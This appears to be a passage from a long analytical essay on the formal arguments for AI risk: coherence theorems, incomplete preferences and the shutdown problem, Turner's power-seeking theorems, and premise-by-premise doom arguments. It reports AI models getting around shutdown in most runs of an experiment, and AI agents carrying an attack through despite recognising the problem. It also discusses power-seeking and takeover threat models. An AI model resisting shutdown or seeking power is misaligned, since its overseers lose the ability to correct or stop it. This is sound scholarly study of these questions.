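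Thornley proved that the rule never makes an agent act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose an agent gives up A and then has to pick one of two other options. If both were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A. So at least one is not worse than A, and the rule allows that one. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only by forbidding the option it prefers of the two. But the rule forbids only options that are worse than A, so the less preferred option would also be worse than A, and we have already ruled out both being worse.

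If the commuter knows that three swaps will cost him £3, he can decide to stop after two, but then he has to refuse a swap that he wants to make. Thornley, commenting as EJT, stressed that an agent with gaps in its preferences uses its past choices only to break ties, whereas an agent with circular preferences must at some point override what it wants.

One reader objected that Thornley's agents avoid dominated strategies only because he replaced one assumption about preferences with others about foresight, backward reasoning and sticking to a rule. Thornley agreed. Real agents rarely know every trade they will be offered, and he would blame any resulting loss on their ignorance, not on their preferences. That is a reasonable defense of the preferences, but it is less reassuring about which agents will do well, since a company that trains trading agents would penalize the loss whatever caused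 it.

### "I'll complete it for you"

Yudkowsky responded to the point about the Complete Class Theorem with "Cool, I'll complete it for you then." For transitivity, he used a money pump like the commuter's, at a penny a trade. For completeness, he said that if the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him build a money pump, and the agent presumably wouldn't object. He said that adding these arguments to the standard theorem gave at least one coherence theorem and so refuted the essay.

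Yudkowsky's answer to a formal critic was better than saying that the critic had missed the point, because it supplied the missing steps, which other people could check. But Thornley's essay had already dealt with the step about completeness, since an agent that follows the Caprice Rule would refuse a trade that left it worse off than an option it had turned down.

The step about transitivity also falls short. The argument about trading in circles rules out only circular strict preferences, but the theorem requires full transitivity. An agent could violate that by preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C. Another commenter found a money pump for this agent. Starting with C, it pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, then accepts a dollar to take C back, which leaves it with C and a dollar poorer. Thornley accepted this, but replied that the pump doesn't work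 if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C instead of being indifferent, because a dollar may then not be enough to make it take C.

Yudkowsky then said that "we care about domination, not representability at all." He compared Thornley's point to picking up a rock and saying the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, with a list of what it does in particular situations, so that everyone could see it being incoherent without being dominated. He had recommended the same kind of exercise to Ngo.

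Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong example, since someone could describe it as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He instead offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with the preferences over A, A-minus and B described above. This example met the logical challenge but didn't describe any of the agent's behaviour.

Another participant made a better contribution by describing an agent that always prefers more apples and more bananas but has no fixed rate of exchange between them, and that follows Thornley's rule. Such an agent might refuse to swap an apple for a banana and also refuse the reverse, much as a dealer buys at one price and sells at a higher one. But it would give up an apple for a banana and $10,000. He asked how an expected utility maximizer would beat this agent if both were put in a simulated world and made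 much more intelligent. This question is closer to what worries people about AI than whether a particular theorem exists, and none of the theorems in the table answers it.

### Whether the definition was fair

Some readers thought that Thornley had refuted his own definition. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser account, on which a coherence theorem shows that agents which avoid shooting themselves in the foot in some specified way must have some specified kind of consistency. This leaves two blanks, and Thornley answered that his opponents could fill them in however they liked. Either the result would be false or it wouldn't support the argument about AI. Three ways of filling in the blanks show what he meant:

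| What the agent avoids | What follows | Problem for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to trade in a circle | It has no circular preferences | True, but its preferences need not fit expected utility |
| Dominated policies, given complete and transitive preferences | It maximizes expected utility | True, but it assumes completeness |
| Dominated strategies, with nothing else assumed | It maximizes expected utility | No cited theorem proves this |

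A reader replied that "coherence theorem" names a rough category, and that its definition shouldn't guarantee that every argument built on it works. Thornley was content to let people use the phrase as they wished, but insisted that the argument needs a premise that is both true and strong enough to support the conclusion, and that nobody had supplied one. This is a good use of a formal version, because a critic who shows that the argument fails on every available reading isn't relying on an unfair choice of words.

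Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that every theorem has assumptions and that anyone who puts a theorem into English leaves some of them out. He thought that writers have to mention the assumptions readers might not accept, but that it was unreasonable to accuse them of error merely for not listing every assumption. He conceded that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense but called the definition "pretty weird". He also said that people, including himself, had already criticized the completeness assumption. By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed about what the theorems prove but disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

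Shah's own standard supports Thornley here. Readers might well not accept completeness once they see that it is assumed, and whether they accept it affects what they try to build. Thornley thinks MIRI's researchers failed to find a formula for an agent that allows shutdown because their belief in the coherence arguments led them to consider only agents with complete preferences. If he is right about that history, the omission closed off a line of research.

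Another reader accused Thornley of quibbling and attacking a weak man. "Weak man or not," Thornley replied, this version of the argument had been prominent on LessWrong for a long time. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* partly supports him. It suggests that one might prove that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent overall ordering "must be executing dominated strategies", and describes this as roughly the kind of thing coherence theorems establish. It mentions caveats only in passing. So Thornley was criticising a version that people held, and correcting it was worthwhile even if a more careful version survives. His criticism would have been unfair only if he had claimed to refute the more careful version too.

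### A robot that only twitches

Shah had argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every agent fits expected utility theory, so fitting it means very little. Thornley later argued instead that some sensible agents don't fit it.

His proof defines, for any agent, a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent actually does after each possible history of the world and 0 to anything else. The agent maximizes this function perfectly. A robot that lies on the floor twitching is therefore an expected utility maximizer, since it can be described as valuing exactly those twitches at exactly those moments. Nobody would expect this robot to take over the world, even though nobody can pump money out of it.

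The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't help much here either. If the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, it faces no lotteries, and the axioms require little more than transitive preferences between outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories, an observer can always find a transitive ordering that fits the agent's behavior by ranking the history that happened above those that didn't. Shah accepted that no one would set out to build an intelligent machine that only twitches, but he said this was a fact about people and how they build things, which is not part of any coherence theorem.

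Ngo defended Shah's conclusion as "broadly correct" in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), although he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it and later lost confidence in two of his own definitions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. A reviewer thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as assuming that an agent pursues goals and concluding that it must then maximize expected utility, not as trying to derive goals from coherence. Shah answered that he had missed the point of expected utility arguments deliberately, because readers came away from Yudkowsky's talks and essays with the stronger claim that coherence implies goals, whether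 or not Yudkowsky intended it, and he wanted to correct that impression.

The dispute continued after the attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A commenter complained that Shah's objection no longer addressed the original argument. Reinforcement learning, the commenter argued, trains an AI by rewarding it for results, and strategies that go in circles earn little reward. So an AI trained this way won't develop an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, even though such a preference is logically possible. The commenter thought this was why the AI agents had carried the attack through.

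The best reply to this comment divides the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in alarming ways. The replier thought the commenter's point about training was a perfectly good reason to believe the first claim. But that reason comes from how people train AI, and Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume the first claim without arguing for it. Shah's one-line proof had exposed the same omission.

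Shah says an agent with gaps fits expected utility and Thornley says it doesn't, but both can be right because they describe the agent's options differently. If the options are an egg, an album and a dollar, no utility function matches the woman's choices. If they are entire histories, including every offer she has refused, some utility function matches anything she does. Thornley holds the options fixed and says this is the right approach. The force of either result therefore depends on what the utility function is defined over, which is the question Ngo asked Yudkowsky in 2021.

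### From a proof to a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gave up on proof and defended a weaker claim. She accepted that any behaviour could be coherent but thought this mattered little, because evidence about AI can change probabilities without ruling anything out. She also pointed out that an agent may have internal conflicts even if an observer can make sense of its behaviour.

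In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of trades. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it and its makers have a reason to make its choices consistent. Competition with more consistent programs may also push it toward consistency.

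Grace expects such an agent to become a less wasteful version of itself rather than one that loves odd sequences of gym purchases. She thinks greater coherence will usually make an agent pursue its goals more forcefully, because waste gets in the way. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, published the following month, also grants that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals.

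This version survives Shah's objection but has some trouble with Thornley's, as another of Grace's examples shows. A creature doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace thinks it will probably end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. In Thornley's terms, the creature has a preferential gap, because changing the price by one blue ball doesn't give it a preference. It would waste five blue balls if it bought a red ball for fifteen and sold it for ten. But if it follows the Caprice Rule, it won't sell a red ball for ten after buying it for fifteen, so it wastes nothing and has no obvious reason to settle on twelve. The pressure Grace describes clearly applies to agents whose preferences conflict, but her argument doesn't establish whether it also removes preferential gaps.

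John Wentworth and David Lorell tried in 2024 to recover an actual theorem. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that moves between states in a world without chance, where only the final state has value. For example, a robot in a three-room house can reach any room at each step but always stays where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, and staying in the hall is optimal only if the reverse is true. The same applies to every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally valuable, in which case any behaviour would be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the policies that are optimal only when all final states are equally valuable are exactly those whose choices contradict one another in a chain linking all the final states.

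This answers Shah for one kind of agent. His construction rewards the robot at every step for whatever it does, and Wentworth and Lorell allow no rewards along the way. They conclude that coherence is a real constraint on agents that act now to bring about something much later. They also acknowledge that Shah knew his point was misleading on its own and was using it to make another one. But their model has no uncertainty, so their result does not cover how an agent should weigh outcomes by probability, and their proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

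Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't fix the problem Thornley found either. It shows that no set of unequal values for the rooms would make the robot's behaviour optimal, but it doesn't show that the robot loses anything. If the robot has no preference between the rooms, and a small bonus wouldn't give it one, then it loses nothing by staying put. They say that coherence is about the preferences an agent reveals by its choices, and that people who have some other kind of preference in mind still need to study revealed preferences. That is a reasonable way to define the subject, but this kind of gap in an agent's preferences is hard to see in its choices unless someone tests it with small bonuses, and the toy model contains no such tests.

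### Agents with no stake in the off switch

Thornley had a practical reason to look for a fault in the coherence argument. If advanced agents can have incomplete preferences without losing out, engineers can try to use the gaps in those preferences to keep the agents from resisting shutdown.

He has a theorem explaining why complete preferences cause trouble. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, such as a good plan to a mediocre one. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be neutral between shutdown and each of these plans. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the mediocre plan, it must prefer the good plan to shutdown, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button while it carries out the good plan. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the good plan, it must prefer shutdown to the mediocre plan, so it has a reason to get the button pressed.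 If its preferences have a gap, the agent can lack a preference between shutdown and either plan while still preferring the good plan to the mediocre one.

Under Thornley's proposal, the coffee robot's designer would not need to find a safe shutdown score. The robot would have preferences between ways of spending the same length of time before shutdown, but none between shorter and longer runs. Disabling the switch would replace a 0.1 chance of early shutdown with a 0.1 chance of completing the errand, and the robot would have no preference between those outcomes. Disabling it would also carry a penalty of 0.01, which the robot would prefer to avoid, so it would leave the switch alone. Without a penalty, the robot would have no reason either to disable the switch or to leave it alone. The proposal therefore relies on interference always carrying some penalty for the robot.

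Thornley hopes to teach agents this pattern through training. He says "Don't manipulate shutdown" is a complicated rule because whether something counts as manipulation depends partly on what people want. "Don't pay costs to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths" doesn't refer to what people want, so he expects it to be easier to learn. He admits that an agent would still have to generalize from its training to new situations. He especially wants to resist the idea that a powerful agent with gaps would later turn itself into an expected utility maximizer, which could revive the old coherence argument.

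Thornley and several collaborators set out to test the proposal in a simple setting, and it has since become a small research programme. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a method for turning any record of an agent's actions into a test of how it handles shutdown, cites three of his papers on the problem. One of them, a February 2025 paper with four co-authors, is about making agents accept shutdown by having them choose at random. This fits his view that an agent with a gap between two options sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

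*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also arrives at incomplete preferences, but by a different route. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it learns about from the human's signals. Each of the robot's acts comes with an instruction either to shut down or to carry on. The proposal requires, among other things, that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title allow one thing to matter infinitely more than another, so the proposal gives up continuity as well as completeness.

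In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem is as hard as these proposals suppose. He restates a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption.

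He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once asked, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working in general, but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. Thorstad accepts the proof of Thornley's theorem and looks for an assumption that a real agent might not satisfy, which is roughly how Thornley responded to the coherence theorems.

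The evidence from current models doesn't yet show which of them is right. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. The models had originally been told to finish a task, so they may have resisted because their instructions were unclear rather than because they had a stable preference for staying on. The experiment didn't test whether the models' preferences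 were complete.

Thorstad also argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. If he is right, companies would have a reason not to build an agent with gaps in its preferences, even if it followed the Caprice Rule and so avoided money pumps. The pressure Grace describes would then come from the agent's makers, even if Thornley is right that nothing in the agent's own preferences pushes it towards completeness.

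## The power-seeking theorems and their author's second thoughts

Unlike Thornley, who looked for a fault in other people's argument, Alex Turner tried to strengthen one. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he turned the best-known argument about power-seeking AI into a theorem. He later told readers that his own explanation of it was practically irrelevant to alignment.

Bostrom, Russell and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued informally that agents with very different goals will want to survive and gain power, because both help with almost any goal. A capable AI may therefore resist its makers even if nobody gave it a drive to survive or dominate. Sceptics such as LeCun and Zador suspected that people who expected this were reading human instincts into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute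 by proving what most goals would lead an ideal agent to do. Shah, a co-author, had argued that coherence alone doesn't make an agent pursue goals. The theorem doesn't contradict him, since it assumes that the agent maximizes some reward.

### Three rooms and an off switch

Suppose a cleaning robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown. The right door leads to a hall, from which the robot can settle permanently in the kitchen, the study or the bedroom. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned at random to these four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. A robot that always ends up in the state with the highest reward therefore takes the right door in three-quarters of the assignments.

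The theorem concerns how many ways of shuffling any set of rewards among the states favour each door. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes going right best instead. Each shuffle that favours the left door therefore has its own counterpart that favours the right, so at least as many shuffles favour the right door as the left. Turner and colleagues proved only this in 2021 and asked whether more such swaps would guarantee a larger majority. Turner later proved that they do. Shutdown can swap rewards with any of the three rooms, so shuffles favour the right door by at least three to one.

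They define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each final state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a robot that has shut down can expect 1/2. A robot in the hall can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, so going right gains power in this sense. But the definition alone doesn't imply that optimal agents gain power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

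### What the count assumes

The figure of three in four comes from the model's assumptions as much as from the house:

| Change to the example | How often the robot goes right |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in 4 |
| The robot picks a door by tossing a coin | 1 in 2 |
| The robot cares only about its next step, and the hall has a random reward too | 1 in 2 |
| Designers make shutdown the best outcome nine times in ten | 1 in 10 |
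| The modeller treats the three rooms as one outcome, "still running" | 1 in 2 |

The counting argument assumes a patient robot that behaves optimally and a neutral spread of goals, in which every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. But real designers try to choose rewards that produce the behaviour they want. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but added that rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking may still be hard to find. They also wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

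One commenter complained that the paper's title could still give the impression that the paper proved a core argument for AI risk. A prominent critic of AI safety, the commenter added, seemed to have read an earlier version as a formalization of the instrumental convergence thesis.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Ngo objected to the assumption of optimal behaviour in an online exchange with Turner. He argued that the best possible arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably have babies born with enormous knowledge, and that we can learn nothing from this about how people behave. Turner answered that a simple model is a reasonable start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere. Ngo replied that some simple models describe a different phenomenon altogether. In his view, an optimal policy is a cheat sheet that happens to look like skill in very simple cases.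 Turner later wrote in an added note that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him had been "a serious error". He still thought we could learn something interesting from the theorems about the goals an agent uses in its own planning.

As early as 2021, Turner said on the podcast AXRP that objective maximization was "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a very powerful AI, a view he based partly on his own theorem. At that stage he was treating the theorem as a warning against building maximizers, which is different from doubting that it describes trained agents.

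In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced the requirement that agents behave optimally with retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as which outcome has which reward, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For every setting that sends the cleaning robot to shutdown, three rearrangements send it to a room. This holds even if the robot always seeks the worst outcome. A robot that shuts down whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

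Whether most settings lead an agent to stay alive depends on what the settings make it value. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has five moves and explores rooms full of traps. Suppose an agent playing the game will die unless it climbs down. If it values the moves themselves, most settings lead it to choose one of the other four, and it dies. If it values what it will see a thousand steps later, most settings lead it to climb down, because most of the scenes it could see by then lie beyond the first room.

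Turner and Tadepalli also suggest why weak agents don't show this behaviour. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can redirect it to the rooms beyond. A better explorer can find both a key in the first room and a sword farther on, so swapping the rewards for the two can make it leave the room to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so will tend to produce agents that seek power. Researchers can test whether more capable algorithms are more retargetable by swapping rewards in simulations, retraining the agents and checking whether their behaviour changes to match.

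The second part depends on a further step, which they also label as speculation. A highly capable trained agent may pursue goals of its own, and different training rewards would give it different goals. The theorem doesn't establish this link between rewards and goals, and without it the argument doesn't apply to the AI systems people actually train.

### "Practically irrelevant to alignment"

Turner soon came to see that link as the main problem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining the first theorem. (An MDP is a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used in his debate with LeCun.) In the note, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do.

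His reason is that reinforcement learning needn't produce a network that wants reward, or one that would keep maximizing it in new situations. During training, rewards determine how the algorithm adjusts the network, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value keys, and where there were plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. The optimal policy for its reward function would have opened the chests, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't apply to this agent.

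When Turner announced the 2022 paper, he said that it made the same mistake about reward to a lesser degree, but that, unlike the first paper, it had a chance of applying to realistic agents. He was harsher in March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024). There he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", because he had written two papers on them, and said that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

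A counting argument infers that training will probably produce some property because most of the possible results have it. Turner's essay gives a case where this inference fails. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible ones. Nearly every function that gives the right answers to those 992 gets most of the others wrong, so counting would lead us to expect that the network won't learn to add. But networks do learn to add, because training favours some functions over others.

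In this essay, Turner mainly disputed the claim that ordinary training will produce AIs that secretly scheme against people. He still worried about people deliberately turning AIs into agents for large projects and about misuse by governments. His example shows that somebody has to find out which goals training favours, not that training favours safe ones. The theorems don't address that question because they count every shuffle equally.

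### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad raises a separate objection that would still apply even if real agents behaved as the theorems describe. He made it in a 2024 working paper and again in the June 2026 paper, so the two are not independent criticisms. He argues that a catastrophe requires much more than agents finding power useful. They would have to pursue some goal so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad finds money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

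The 2021 theorem supports the claim that agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad points out that this claim belongs at a later stage of the argument. It helps answer someone who says that people could just turn off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is only better able to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad's objection seems correct, and Turner and colleagues had conceded much of it when they called the step to taking resources from others a conjecture.

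In his most inventive objection, Thorstad replaces the house's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has ten states in which the agent can settle, and there are still three rooms behind the right door, the best outcome lies in Dreamland ten times in thirteen. The theorem that seemed to show that agents avoid shutdown now implies that they usually choose Dreamland over the rooms.

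A defender could accept this result, but then engineers would have an easy way to make agents safe. The defender could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. That answer is more sensible, but it gives up the neutral count.

Dreamland does little to weaken the informal argument, which never relied on counting outcomes. For Russell's coffee robot, ten ways of counting sheep are no better than a shutdown, because none of them gets the coffee fetched. The informal argument is about what helps with a given goal, while the theorem is about how many goals favour each branch. Their conclusions match for the cleaning robot but differ in Dreamland.

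Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more criminal versions of his values without making him any more likely to hold them. He thinks a superintelligent AI with even an imperfect ability to learn morality would similarly be unlikely to acquire values that favour disempowering people.

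His evidence for this is weaker than his criticism of the theorem. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but not how a more capable agent would act in the middle of a task. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident recognized the problem and continued anyway.

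### Goals that training leaves open

The best formal reply to the charge of neutrality is to count only the goals that fit an agent's training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider what an agent trained with a particular reward function might do in a new situation. Many reward functions give the same rewards throughout training but different rewards in states the agent hasn't met. Krakovna and Kramar show that swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting doesn't change any reward it received in training. Under their assumptions, the agent gets more reward from the new function by avoiding shutdown.

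In their model, the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step is then worth 10 in total, so the shutdown reward would have to be more than 10 for the agent to prefer shutdown. The one-time reward makes it easier to prove that the agent avoids shutdown, but it results from a choice about how to represent shutdown. In Turner's first model, the shutdown state kept giving its reward forever.

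Their approach is an improvement because it doesn't require designers to choose rewards at random. But it still uses the possibilities that training leaves open to predict what the agent will do. If training favours some of those possibilities, as it does with addition, counting them may again mislead.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) does not rely on counting. It argues that advanced systems will probably learn some broad goals that people don't want, and that many such goals give a system reason to seek power. A system with these goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, so it would receive high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals behind its behaviour. This argument supplies the account of training that the theorems lack, but it is informal, and anyone who defends the conclusion this way is relying on it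 rather than on the theorems.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but often predicts little. In many situations, no option gives an agent more power than another in a sense that matters for most goals. One plan might bring money and another secrecy, for example, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. He expects the thesis to predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since that would help with almost anything. This partly answers Thorstad, because the prediction should work best in the catastrophic cases. But Tarsney doesn't claim to defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and an agent that sees the advantages of absolute power may still care more about something else, as Thorstad does at the bank.

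### A sound intuition or borrowed authority?

The intuition may have been sound and the theorem an inaccurate version of it. Dreamland supports this reading, because the theorem's result changes with the number of sheep-counting states while the informal reason for staying on does not. Alternatively, people may have trusted the intuition more because of a theorem about something else. That can't be true of Omohundro and Bostrom, who made their arguments years before the theorem existed. But anyone who became more confident because of the theorem, and who thought it was about trained AI systems, should become less confident again.

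Turner's own account counts more heavily against the informal argument than either lesson does. In the 2024 essay, he accuses Bostrom of wrongly assuming that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize reward. If he is right, his theorem faithfully reproduced a mistake that was already in the literature. But that mistake is about where an agent's goals come from, and Russell's argument requires only that the robot has the goal of fetching coffee, regardless of how it got that goal.

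An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train many agents on the kinds of tasks companies actually set, then put them in new environments where they can avoid shutdown. They would separately vary the number of outcomes available to an agent that stays on and whether shutdown would interfere with its task. Under a neutral count, going from three rooms to nine should raise the rate of avoidance from 75 to 90 percent. If the rate instead depends on whether shutdown would interfere with the task, and not on the number of rooms, the intuition is sound but the theorem is the wrong explanation for it. If capable agents avoid shutdown when researchers assign rewards at random but accept it after ordinary training, the theorem made the intuition seem better supported than it was.

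Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment weakly supports the intuition, because a shutdown would have kept the models from finishing their task. But the researchers did not vary the number of outcomes. Even a clear result would not refute Thorstad's objection, since an agent can avoid shutdown to finish a set of maths problems without wanting control over anyone.

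## When the argument is written out as numbered premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a standard source for the argument that advanced AI will end in ruin, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers replied that he saw plenty of considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and he eventually suggested a version himself. Jonathan Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought the two had partly talked past each other.

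Carlsmith had already written the argument as premises in 2021. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlined it, drawing on what she called countless conversations, and then listed the holes she saw in it. But Chalmers still lacked a version that the argument's originators accepted as theirs. Matthew Barnett had similar trouble that December. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* he explained that he disagreed with the usual case at so many points that he didn't know which ones its supporters cared about. Two years later, he and his colleagues at Mechanize were still complaining about missing premises.

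### Two answers to Chalmers

Erhardt's own attempt has sixteen numbered statements. In the central ones, he claims that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one. He also claims that people will use gradient descent to give AIs their utility functions, and that gradient descent is unreliable. He supports the first claim by pointing out that resources are limited, so pursuing one utility function leaves less for the others. To support the claim that gradient descent is unreliable, he compares it to natural selection, which gave humans various substitute goals instead of the goal of spreading their genes.

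Erhardt warns that not every step is deductively valid, and the numbering makes the weak ones easy to find. A process can be unreliable without being random, just as a poor archer usually misses the bullseye but still lands most of her arrows near it. Turner's example of the network that learned to add illustrates the same point about training. The step from limited resources to hostility is also too quick, because neighbours with different tastes compete for land and money without having hostile values. A defender could add that an AI, unlike a neighbour, might be strong enough to take everything and have no reason not to. This would improve the argument, but Erhardt didn't include it as a premise.

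Rob Bensinger of MIRI had published his answer five days earlier, under the title *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He called the structure artificial because the real case, in his view, rests on many lines of evidence, and the ones that matter most differ from person to person and are hard to draw out. His premises concern "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. Slightly shortened, they are:

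1. By default, such AIs will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. By default, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. By default, developers will scale up early systems until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then, given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
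5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger considers the fourth premise fairly obvious, but whether it holds depends on how strong the defaults are. If each of the first three premises has a probability of 0.95 given the earlier ones, the probability that all three are true is 0.86. At 0.8 each, it is only 0.51. Bensinger foresaw this objection and says he could either switch to a probabilistic argument or stipulate that a "strong default" is one strong enough to make the fourth premise true. The stipulation does make the fourth premise true, but readers then can't tell how much evidence the first three need.

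Bensinger is open about what the list leaves out. He gathers supporting essays under each premise and often says that no standard source exists. He knows of no good resource that fully explains why MIRI expects such AIs to pursue goals by default, and says MIRI has never written up all its reasons for expecting them to be very powerful. He quotes Soares, whose main reason for thinking alignment looks hard is that "this has been my experience from actually working on these problems". Such experience can be good evidence, but a critic can't inspect it. Bensinger also expects many of the difficulties to be ones that nobody has noticed yet.

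Bensinger worded some of the list as a concession to Chalmers's likely readers. In an earlier essay, he had avoided talking about an AI's goals and argued instead that almost any series of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state is dangerous. He also wrote about human survival in the list, although he cares more about whether the AIs would create anything of value in our place. He published the list without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it, so Chalmers still didn't have a canonical version.

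The list still let readers raise specific objections that would have been hard to raise against "many lines of evidence". One reader objected to the first premise, arguing that an AI indifferent to humans would want to kill them only if it could replace everything human industry does for it. The same reader complained that the third premise combines two very different abilities, understanding one's situation and being able to kill everyone. Another asked whether "par-human" reasoning meant the reasoning of one person or of humanity as a whole. Bensinger tentatively suggested the level of the top 5 percent of Americans with science PhDs.

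### What counts as the main argument

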